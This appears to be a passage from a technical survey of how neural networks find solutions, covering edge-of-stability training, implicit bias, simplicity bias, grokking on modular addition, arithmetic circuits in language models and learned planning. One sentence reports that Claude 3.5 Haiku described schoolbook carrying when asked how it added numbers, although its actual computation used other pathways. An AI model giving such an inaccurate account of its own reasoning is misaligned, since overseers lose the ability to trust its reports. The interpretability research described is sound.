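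### At the edge of stability

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η. The weights then start to oscillate, but they usually neither diverge nor settle in a flatter region, the two outcomes that the algebra for a quadratic suggests. Instead, the loss keeps falling over the long run while the sharpness hovers around 2/η. *Rod Flow* (2026) divides this process into a smooth descent, a turbulent stretch with large gradient spikes, and a steadier phase at the limit.

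A loss with two weights, x and y, shows how training can avoid diverging. Let the loss be ½yx², a valley whose floor is at x = 0 and whose sharpness is y. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηy, so for η = 0.1 the oscillation in x grows once y exceeds 20. But the same step lowers y by ½ηx². The bigger the oscillation, the faster the valley flattens, until y drops below 20 and the oscillation dies down. In a real network, other parts of the loss then push the sharpness up again, and the cycle repeats.

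*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes a related effect called the *catapult phase*. If the step size is large for the starting weights, training first lowers the sharpness, which later climbs back to 2/η.

A network that starts at an exact but overly sharp solution would therefore probably oscillate and move toward flatter weights rather than diverge. Those weights might compute the same function, as in the a·b·x example, or only approximate it.

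The rule that stable solutions have sharpness below 2/η still describes the end of training fairly well. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function and proves that gradient descent on it finishes with sharpness just under this limit, as it does on networks, even though the sharpness is often above the limit during training. Training before that point is harder to analyze. *Edge Flow* (2026) notes that standard proofs break down even for convex losses because they rely on the loss falling at every step.

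The *central flow* is a useful approximation that replaces the jagged path of gradient descent with a smooth descent that is kept out of regions sharper than 2/η. Its original derivation was heuristic. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives it as a formal limit for losses that combine a very steep part with an ordinary one, where the step size η shrinks in proportion as the steep part gets steeper. If only the step size shrank, 2/η would rise above any sharpness that training reaches, and the oscillations would never start.

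All of this applies to gradient descent on the full training set. The sharpness limit there, 2/η, also changes with the step size η. In the 2021 experiments, lowering the step size partway through training made the sharpness rise immediately, and it stopped only at the new, higher limit. A decaying step size therefore allows sharper solutions late in training. These could include an exact solution that was unstable earlier, but also the ones that memorize noise.

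## Among solutions that fit, what decides which one is found?

A limit on the step size rules out the sharpest solutions, but it usually leaves many others that fit the training data equally well. Researchers have proved which of these gradient descent finds for linear classifiers.

A linear classifier with weights w predicts the label +1 for an input x if the score w·x is positive, and −1 if it is negative. If some w classifies every training example correctly, the data are *linearly separable*, and infinitely many other weights also classify every example correctly. The *margin* of a classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that when gradient descent minimizes the logistic loss, log(1 + e<sup>−y(w·x)</sup>) for an example x with label y, on such data, the direction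 of w converges to the one with the largest margin. This holds for any starting weights if the step size is small enough, even though the loss has no term for the margin.

The reason is the exponential in the loss. On separable data the loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. In the gradient, each correctly classified example is multiplied by about e<sup>−s</sup>, where s is its score. An example with a score of 5 therefore counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 15. As the scores grow, only the examples nearest the boundary still matter. The weights end up pointing along a weighted sum of those examples, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin boundary.

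This takes a long time. After t steps, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the remaining error in direction is proportional to 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of a thousand but only halves the error in direction. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why more training can improve accuracy on new data long after the training errors are gone. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that standard theorems guarantee that linear classifiers with large margins generalize well.

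The optimizer matters too. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with input (2, 1) and correct answer 2. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit it exactly. Starting from zero, three methods find three different solutions:

| Method | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Prediction for the input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.40 |
| Equal-sized steps for every weight, a simplified Adam | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.67 |
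| Changing only the weight with the steepest slope | (1, 0) | 0 |

Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the input, and when the weights start at zero, it finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. From any other starting point, it finds the nearest solution. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this minimum-norm rule plays the same role in regression as the maximum margin does in classification. In classification, however, the weights grow without limit, so the starting point eventually stops mattering.

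### Five meanings of "simple"

In the table above, (1, 0) uses the fewest inputs and (0.80, 0.40) has the smallest norm, so which solution is simpler depends on the measure. Researchers who write that networks prefer simple functions may mean any of these:

- *Low frequency:* the output varies slowly as the input changes. For functions of bits, this means that most of the function consists of parities of few bits.
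- *Low sensitivity:* changing one part of the input rarely changes the output.
- *Few features:* the output depends on only a few properties of the input.
- *Short description:* a short program or formula computes the function.
- *Small norm:* small weights are enough to compute it.

These measures often agree, but parity separates them. The table compares three functions of seven bits, with sensitivity averaged over all inputs:

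| Function | Bits it uses | Average sensitivity | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 1 | 1 | very short |
| Parity of all seven bits | 7 | 7 | very short |
| A typical random list of answers | 7 | about 3.5 | about 128 bits |

The random list is simpler than parity by sensitivity but far more complex by description length. Frequency gives the same ranking as sensitivity, because the average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function of bits equals the average number of bits per term, weighted by each term's share of the mean square. Ordinary networks fail on long parities, so gradient descent can't simply be finding the solution with the shortest description.

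Counting parameters is no better. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter α. Any number of points can be placed so that, whichever of them one chooses, some value of α makes the curve positive at those points and not at the others.

### The case for the architecture

Perhaps gradient descent finds simple functions mainly because they take up more of weight space. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights in their network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and counted how often each function came up. The counts fit a formula in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(r ln N), where N is 2<sup>128</sup>, the number of possible functions. Under this formula, the most common function would fill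 about 1.1% of weight space, and the rarest would be 39 orders of magnitude rarer. Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws can't measure probabilities much below one in ten billion.

All the common functions were simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could greatly shorten their lists of 128 answers. This agrees with a general bound from information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2<sup>−aK(f)+b</sup>

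where K(f) is an estimate of the function's description length and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. Each extra bit of description lowers the maximum probability by the same factor. But the bound is only a ceiling, so a function with a short description can still be rare.

Volume would explain what training finds if SGD landed on each function about as often as random sampling does. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this. If random weights give the function f with probability P(f), then sampling until the network fits the training set S gives f with probability

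P<sub>B</sub>(f|S) = P(f)/P(S)

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Mingard and colleagues typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per setting and counted how often each function appeared. They treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same yes-or-no answers on a test set. The settings included fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, trained on images, film reviews and radar data with SGD or variants such as Adam.

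The two probabilities matched closely, even though P<sub>B</sub> varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions. The choice of optimizer made a small but measurable difference. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main reason networks generalize, and that SGD's bias has a smaller effect.

The comparison has two weak points. The researchers estimated P<sub>B</sub> from a mathematical model that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, instead of sampling real networks. They also stopped most runs as soon as the network fit the training set, which left little time for a slow drift toward larger margins.

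In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) sampled real networks by "guess and check", which draws all the weights at random, tests whether the network classifies every training example correctly, and starts again if it doesn't. The networks had more than 10,000 weights and sorted images into two classes, with between 2 and 32 training examples. The method can't handle many more examples than that, because random guesses would match 32 labels only once in about four billion tries.

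Chiang and colleagues found that the sampled networks did about as well on new images as SGD-trained networks with a similar loss. The same architecture could also fit the training set while getting all 10,000 test images wrong, but random sampling rarely finds such solutions. Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis*, according to which solutions that generalize well fill much more of weight space than those that do not.

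### The case for the training process

The solution gradient descent finds also depends on the path it takes. For example, a network that multiplies each feature by two weights in a row, so that its output is a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, can express exactly the same functions as an ordinary linear model, but it learns them in a different order.

Let the right answer be 4x₁ + x₂, where the features are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. Write p for the product ab of one feature and s for its correct value, which is 4 or 1. If a and b start equal and the steps are very small, p grows at the rate

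dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

Both products grow slowly while near zero, but the one with the larger target grows faster. If both start at one millionth, the first reaches half its final value at about t = 1.9 and the second at about t = 6.9. The loss, half the mean squared error, falls from 8.5 to 0.5, stays nearly flat, and then falls to zero. During the flat stretch, the weights are close to a saddle point where the first feature's weight is correct and the second's is zero. An ordinary linear model would learn both features at the same relative speed.

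This staged process, called *saddle-to-saddle* learning, resembles how networks learn a staircase function. It favors solutions with few features, because training can stop as soon as the features learned so far fit the data.

That preference depends on small starting weights. In the earlier case of a single example with input (2, 1) and answer 2, suppose each feature has the weight u² − v², with u and v both starting at α. The network then outputs zero at first for any α. With very small steps and the same architecture, data and optimizer, α = 0.01 leads to the weights (0.995, 0.010), which use almost only the first feature, while α = 10 leads to (0.80, 0.40), the solution with the smallest norm.

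### Experiments that separate the two

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found that the starting weights had also affected Chiang and colleagues' comparison. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with each method on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and random sampling averaged 82.8%. With smaller, standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while random sampling stayed about the same.

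The earlier initialization used weights between −1 and 1, which produce very large scores. Once such a network classifies every example correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny, so SGD nearly stops while the margin is still small. Random sampling doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by a positive constant doesn't change how these networks classify examples.

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Making them wider helped SGD but did little for random sampling, so that benefit comes from training. Both methods did worse with deeper networks, which suggests that the architecture causes the harm.

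The architecture still contributes much of the accuracy in this experiment. Guessing would give about 50%, so random sampling's 82.8% must come from the way the network turns weights into functions. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), Chiang and colleagues' result holds with a different loss function but disappears if the network is replaced with one designed to have no preference for simple functions.

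Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to 600 training images, far too many for guess and check. They used networks whose weights, between about 76,000 and 152,000 of them, can only be +1 or −1. Their method takes a random walk through the weights and steers it away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The amount of steering needed reveals how many weight settings have each combination. For the base network on handwritten digits, the test accuracies were:

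| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The gap shrank from about 30 percentage points to 13.5. It also generally shrank for the other networks and for images of clothing. Pakman and colleagues conclude that training matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's influence grows with more data.

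The error rates on handwritten digits support this less clearly. Random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing images, this ratio fell. The gradient-trained networks used Adam and a special method for two-valued weights, so the results may not carry over to ordinary networks.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues asked how long the influence of the starting weights lasts. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), they trained more than 6,250 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the random starting weights by different constants and measured the difference in test accuracy between the best and worst starting scale. The optimizers included Adam and Muon, a newer method that evens out the size of each update across the directions of a weight matrix. With batches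 of 128 images and a nine-layer network, the results were:

| Training recipe | Spread in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, step size 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, step size 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, step size 0.01, with a strong L2 penalty | 0.3 |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Muon, step size 0.001 | 4.0 |
| A well-tuned standard SGD recipe | 0.0 |

In the first row, every starting scale led to more than 99.5% accuracy on the training images, so fitting the data did not erase the effect of the starting scale. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 did not erase it either. The tuned recipe, which combined a large step size, momentum, a mild penalty and varied images, also had the highest accuracy in the study, at 94.2%.

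The small network a·b·x shows why longer training helps so little. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab. One step changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga, and therefore

a² − b² → (a² − b²)(1 − η²g²)

The difference a² − b² reflects how unbalanced the weights were at the start. If η is 0.001 and g is 1, each step removes only a millionth of this difference. A step size ten times larger removes it a hundred times faster. An L2 penalty removes a share proportional to η instead of η². Das and colleagues proved that in this kind of model, Adam-like rescaling also removes the difference at a rate proportional to η.

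Das and colleagues infer that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from training and not from the parameter-function map, but their experiment can't support a conclusion that strong. Their networks use batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, so multiplying that layer's starting weights by a constant mostly changes how fast the layer learns and barely changes the function it computes. If the weights are 25 times larger, their gradients are 25 times smaller, and each SGD step is 625 times smaller relative to the weights. Adam rescales its steps, so for Adam the factor is only about 25, which may explain part of its advantage. The study is strong evidence that the training procedure affects which solution a network finds. But the networks began with much the same bias toward some functions at every starting scale, so the study doesn't show that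 training erases the architecture's bias.

Architecture and training therefore both matter, and no single percentage captures how much each contributes. Random sampling from a suitable architecture does much better than chance, and a good training recipe can improve on it considerably.

### When the simple feature is the wrong one

A bias toward simple features can keep a network from using better ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this on synthetic data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. A single threshold on one input separated the two classes, apart from some noise. Other inputs predicted the class perfectly but needed several thresholds, because the classes alternated along them. The networks relied only on the simple, noisy input. Shuffling the complex inputs among the test examples barely affected accuracy, while shuffling the simple one reduced accuracy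 to chance.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a way to predict when a network will switch to the better feature. They apply minimum description length. For a rule that takes L bits to describe and leaves an average of c bits to encode each label, the total cost for N examples is

L + N·c

An ideal compressor, which always picks the cheapest rule, switches from rule 1 to a more complex rule 2 when N passes

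N\* = (L₂ − L₁)/(c₁ − c₂)

For example, a feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time leaves about 0.47 bits per label to encode, while a perfect feature leaves none. If the perfect feature takes 5,000 more bits to describe, the switch to it comes at about 10,700 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this on colored images of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether each digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's color also predicted the answer, but the relationship varied between several groups of images. A small watermark identified each image's group, but to use the watermark, the network had to memorize many arbitrary patterns.

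With few examples, the networks relied on color, and with more they switched to the digit's shape. In a second version of the task, shape was simpler but less accurate, and more data made the networks switch from shape to the watermarks. That lowered the training loss but made the networks less reliable on images from new groups. More data can therefore make a network more or less robust, depending on which feature it switches to.

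Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change.

The way Marty and colleagues measure complexity also limits what the result explains. They train networks on data in which only one feature is informative, and add up the extra loss on new examples until the network has learned that feature. By this measure, a feature is complex if this kind of network needs many examples to learn it. The theory therefore predicts how features compete once the difficulty of each is known, but doesn't explain why a feature is difficult. For a long parity, the total would keep growing because the network would never learn it. It is also unclear whether the networks of Shah and colleagues would have switched from the simple feature if given more data, as an ideal compressor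 would, or whether gradient descent would have kept them on it.

### Does simplicity explain generalization?

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn argue that preferring simple functions does not by itself explain why networks work well on new data. Classical learning theory links generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of functions. If a class cannot fit arbitrary labels, then with enough examples, every function in it probably has similar training and test errors. Modern networks can fit random labels almost perfectly, so these guarantees do not apply to them.

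In newer accounts, training instead picks a simple *individual* function from a very flexible class. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to generalization. Even the margin theorems for linear classifiers are about a class, the set of all classifiers with a large enough margin. Description length also depends on the language used, and the norm depends on how the network is parametrized. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data sound like Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

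The closest thing to the missing theorem is probably a *PAC-Bayes* bound, which Valle Pérez and colleagues applied to networks. Suppose one samples random weights until the network fits all m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the expected error rate ε on new examples satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)]/(m − 1)

where P(S) is again the probability that random weights fit the training set. With 10,000 examples, δ = 1% and P(S) = 10<sup>−400</sup>, the error is at most about 9%. Random labels usually have a P(S) of around 2<sup>−10,000</sup> or less, for which the bound allows an error of about 50%, no better than a coin flip. So the bound can distinguish data that suit the network from data that do not, without any definition of simplicity. To apply it to SGD, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples the solutions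 that fit roughly evenly, and Peleg and Hein's results count against that assumption, at least for small training sets.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that bounds of this kind are useful only if the data suit the network's built-in biases, and the bound does not explain why real data do. They consider whether the world is simple in the relevant sense, or whether the way people collect and label data makes the patterns in them simple. They also consider explanations for particular kinds of data, such as the statistical structure of photographs. A bias toward low sensitivity, for example, suits photographs because changing one pixel rarely changes what a photograph shows, but it is a poor fit for parity, where changing any bit changes the answer.

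## Which algorithms are found inside trained networks?

Researchers can also look for the algorithm directly inside a trained network. The best-understood example is addition modulo a prime. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but kept failing on the rest. Accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed jump is called *grokking*.

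### Adding angles

The trained network places the numbers around a circle. At frequency k, the number a gets the angle 2πka/p, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle. Adding two numbers then becomes adding two angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. The attention and feedforward layers add the angles with the school identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

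and its counterpart for the sine. The last step gives each possible answer c a score, summed over a few frequencies:

score(c) = Σ<sub>k</sub> cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

All the cosines reach their maximum of 1 together only at the right answer. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the scores are:

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
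| Frequency k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.69 to 2.5. With p = 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only 0.0015, because neighboring numbers are very close on the circle. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

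Experiments that removed parts of the network's computation confirmed this account. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the components of the output scores at these five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the corresponding directions from the feedforward layer's activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

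### What weight decay does

Nanda and colleagues trained their networks with *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, much as an L2 penalty does. Without weight decay or some other regularization, the networks never grokked.

They divided training into three phases. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized. From then until pass 9,400, the Fourier method (the method based on these waves) developed, though accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. The researchers could tell because deleting the five frequencies hurt performance on the training pairs more and more. In the third phase, the memorized answers disappeared and test accuracy jumped. Weight decay favors the Fourier method because it fits the data with smaller weights than memorization needs. The same kind of pressure toward small weights broke the hand-set counter that needed a weight of 127.

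Weight decay does not seem to create the waves by itself. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a two-layer network in which each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies. From small starting weights, the loss alone makes every frequency grow. In each neuron, one frequency's growth speeds up until it dominates. That frequency starts out large, and its waves in the neuron's input and output weights happen to line up well. Weight decay then prunes the others. The proofs use squared activations instead of ReLU, but a network trained with ReLU kept its perfect accuracy when the researchers replaced ReLU with squaring after training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives weight decay a larger role, as a threshold that determines whether the Fourier structure forms.

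Each neuron scores the possible answers only roughly. Summing over many neurons cancels most of the errors, but in the idealized version of this two-layer network, 2a and 2b still score higher than the other wrong answers. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the right answer 2 scores 1.5 in suitable units, 1 and 3 (2a and 2b modulo 5) score 0.25, and 0 and 4 score −1.

### Clocks and pizzas

There is more than one way to add the angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method above the *clock*. It has to multiply a's coordinates by b's, which attention can do. In networks whose attention was fixed and uniform, they found a different method, the *pizza*, which averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies in a direction that reveals the sum, and the network works out which slice of the disc it is in. At each frequency, the scores are

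|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor shrinks as the two points move apart. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the center, although the two pairs have different sums. Using several circles with different frequencies can help, because points that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of a pizza network's circles, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

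For each circle in this network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. Changing the strength of attention or the width of the network could abruptly change which of the two algorithms the network learned. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the neurons by frequency, and plotted each group's activity for every pair of inputs. The plots for both networks showed the same filled disc, which averaging two points on a circle produces. A pure clock would show only the rim. They conclude that the pure clock does not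 occur naturally in practice.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe all these networks as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders after division by several smaller ones. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the right answer is in all the sets. They proved that random frequencies are enough if their number is proportional to log p. For p = 113, their formula implies that four frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the right answer 0.4 or more ahead of every other, which is consistent with the five that Nanda and colleagues found.

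Whether training found one algorithm or two therefore depends on how finely we distinguish algorithms. The shared disc is good evidence that the networks have a common first stage, but they are not interchangeable, because the scores of Zhong and colleagues' two main networks depended to very different degrees on the distance between a and b.

### When algebra decides the outcome

An ordinary network can memorize its training data instead of learning the Fourier method. In *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) built a network that usually cannot memorize. It receives each number a as the complex number ω<sup>a</sup>, a point on the unit circle, where ω = e<sup>2πi/p</sup>, and must output the point for the answer. Its activation function, z<sup>k</sup>, is *holomorphic*, meaning that it has a derivative as a function of a complex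 number.

For k = 2, a neuron computes

(w₁ω<sup>a</sup> + w₂ω<sup>b</sup>)² = w₁²ω<sup>2a</sup> + 2w₁w₂ω<sup>a+b</sup> + w₂²ω<sup>2b</sup>

The network's output is a mixture of these three waves, however many neurons it has. It can therefore compute a + b but not a + 2b, which needs k = 3. More generally, it can compute ma + nb, for small non-negative m and n, only if m + n = k. It cannot compute the product ab for any k below p.

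Kam and colleagues trained networks on 39 tasks modulo 97, with five values of k and three random starts each. The algebra correctly predicted 584 of the 585 outcomes. The exception was one start on a + 5b with k = 6, which matched the prediction after longer training with a cap on the gradients. No network memorized its training pairs without also solving the unseen ones.

The headline figure overstates how hard the test was, because the algebra had already ruled out success in 510 of the runs. The other 75 runs tested gradient descent itself, and it found the solution in 74 of them. So in this setting gradient descent could reach almost every solution the network could express, whereas in ordinary networks it fails to reach long parities even though they are expressible.

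With the numbers fixed on a circle, the network succeeded on between three and seven of the 39 tasks, depending on k. When training also adjusted the positions of the numbers, the network succeeded on 38 tasks for every k and every start, and failed only on ab. The table of correct outputs for ab has rank 97, while this network can produce only tables of rank at most k + 1, regardless of the numbers' positions.

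Kam and colleagues also connected this extreme case to ordinary ReLU networks by passing the input through a bottleneck layer of d numbers. With d of 1 or 2, the network could not fit even the training pairs. With 4 or 8, it memorized them but did not generalize within 50,000 steps. With 16 or more, it grokked, and the delay before it generalized shrank from about 15,000 steps at d = 16 to about 5,000 at d = 128. More capacity made the general method appear sooner here, even though it also made memorizing easier.

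### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with much else, and their methods look messier. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters on short problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced one component's activity at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed.

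When Llama3-8B does arithmetic, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the later feedforward layers build up the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to produce most of this effect. Many follow a narrow rule. For example, one activates on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others activate when an input falls within a certain range.

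Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such heuristic. They counted a match when the problems that activated a neuron overlapped enough with those the heuristic predicted. Disabling the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy more on the problems it covers than on others. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. The study used only problems that the models had answered correctly, so the heuristics have to explain correct answers as well as errors.

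*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It reports that three mid-sized models add by the clock method, representing numbers as a helix that combines a straight line for size with circles of several periods, such as 10 and 100. Both studies included GPT-J, so a difference between models cannot explain the disagreement.

The two accounts can both be right, because they describe different parts of the computation. A helix stores a number, and the neurons that read it must convert its position on the helix into scores for particular answers. A neuron that reads the straight part will look like a rule about ranges, and one that reads the circle of period 10 will look like a rule about last digits. If some neurons raise the scores of answers between 150 and 165 and others raise the scores of answers ending in 8, then 158 gets the highest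 total. Neurons in a modular addition network would also look like a collection of rules if examined one at a time.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a similar division of labor in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another determined that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and the two results combined to give 95. When asked how it had done this, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

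The labels still imply different behavior. A systematic algorithm should work on every number the helix can represent, while a bag of heuristics should fail wherever too few rules overlap. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the rules cover all the inputs than whether a neuron looks like a heuristic.

### Shortcuts through automata

An *automaton* is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time and changes state by a fixed rule. For example, an automaton with two states can compute parity. The obvious way to simulate an automaton takes one step per symbol, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't do this for long inputs. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied how transformers can get around this limit.

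Each symbol an automaton reads acts as a function from the old state to the new one, and these functions can be combined in any grouping that keeps their order. A network can combine neighboring pairs in one layer, then pairs of pairs in the next, so eight symbols need three layers and a thousand need ten. Liu and colleagues proved that this works for every automaton, and that a large class of automata needs only a constant number of layers, however long the input is. To compute parity, for example, the network can count the ones and check whether the total is odd.

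Transformers trained by gradient descent learned such shortcuts and were nearly perfectly accurate on new strings from the training distribution, but their accuracy fell on longer strings and on strings with a different proportion of ones. The high accuracy is consistent with transformers' poor results on parity, because here the training data gave the correct state after every symbol.

In random strings of 100 bits, the number of ones falls between 35 and 65 about 99.8% of the time, so training determines the network's answers for those counts and barely constrains its answers for the rest. The network's method is correct for typical strings, while the two-state machine would work on all strings.

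Training can also produce different shortcuts for the same task. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track a series of rearrangements, and each model learned one of two methods. One method combined the rearrangements in a tree. The other first computed whether the overall rearrangement took an odd or even number of swaps, then used a tree to determine the rest.

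### Search and planning

Here, a network counts as planning if it represents future actions and uses them to choose its current one. The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on the game, with no planning procedure built in. The network solved more levels when given extra computing steps before its first move.

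*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for the agent's plan in its network's activity. For each square of the board, a linear formula could predict from that activity whether the agent would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. Over successive computing steps, these plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The researchers then wrote a different plan into the network's activity, and the agent usually followed it, even along a route it would not otherwise have taken. This intervention is much stronger evidence of planning than the formula alone, which could have picked up information that the network never used.

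*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found similar control over future moves in a network with 1.29 million parameters. The agent sometimes walked in circles on hard levels, which gave the network more computing steps before it committed to a push. A later study by some of the same researchers traced part of the mechanism and found a simple form of backtracking. When a planned route runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases its last steps, so another route can take over.

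The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network without that search. They chose puzzles that a weaker network failed, and replaced the network's activity on one square with its activity in a slightly altered position. Replacing the activity on the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. A simple probe predicted that second move with 92% accuracy.

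The puzzles were a selected set, each with one clearly best line of play, so the result shows that the network looks ahead in some positions but not how often it does so. Looking ahead along a single line is also not full search, which requires comparing alternative lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that the network considers more than one line and uses information from up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

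Graph problems show more clearly where learned search fails. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the next step on a path between two points. With carefully balanced training examples, the networks learned a real search method, in which every point keeps a set of the points it can reach and each layer merges these sets, so the distance covered can double with every layer. But training succeeded less often as the graphs grew, and neither using larger networks nor having them write out intermediate steps solved the problem. The networks could have expressed the method for graphs of those sizes, so this looks like another failure of training.

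In graph neural networks, each node repeatedly collects information from its neighbors. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) proved in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* that such a network can learn shortest paths from a suitable finite set of small graphs and stay accurate on graphs of any size. The training loss must include a penalty that limits how sharply the output can change, and it must be low enough. The theorem does not prove that gradient descent reaches such a low loss.

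### Is deep learning a search for programs?

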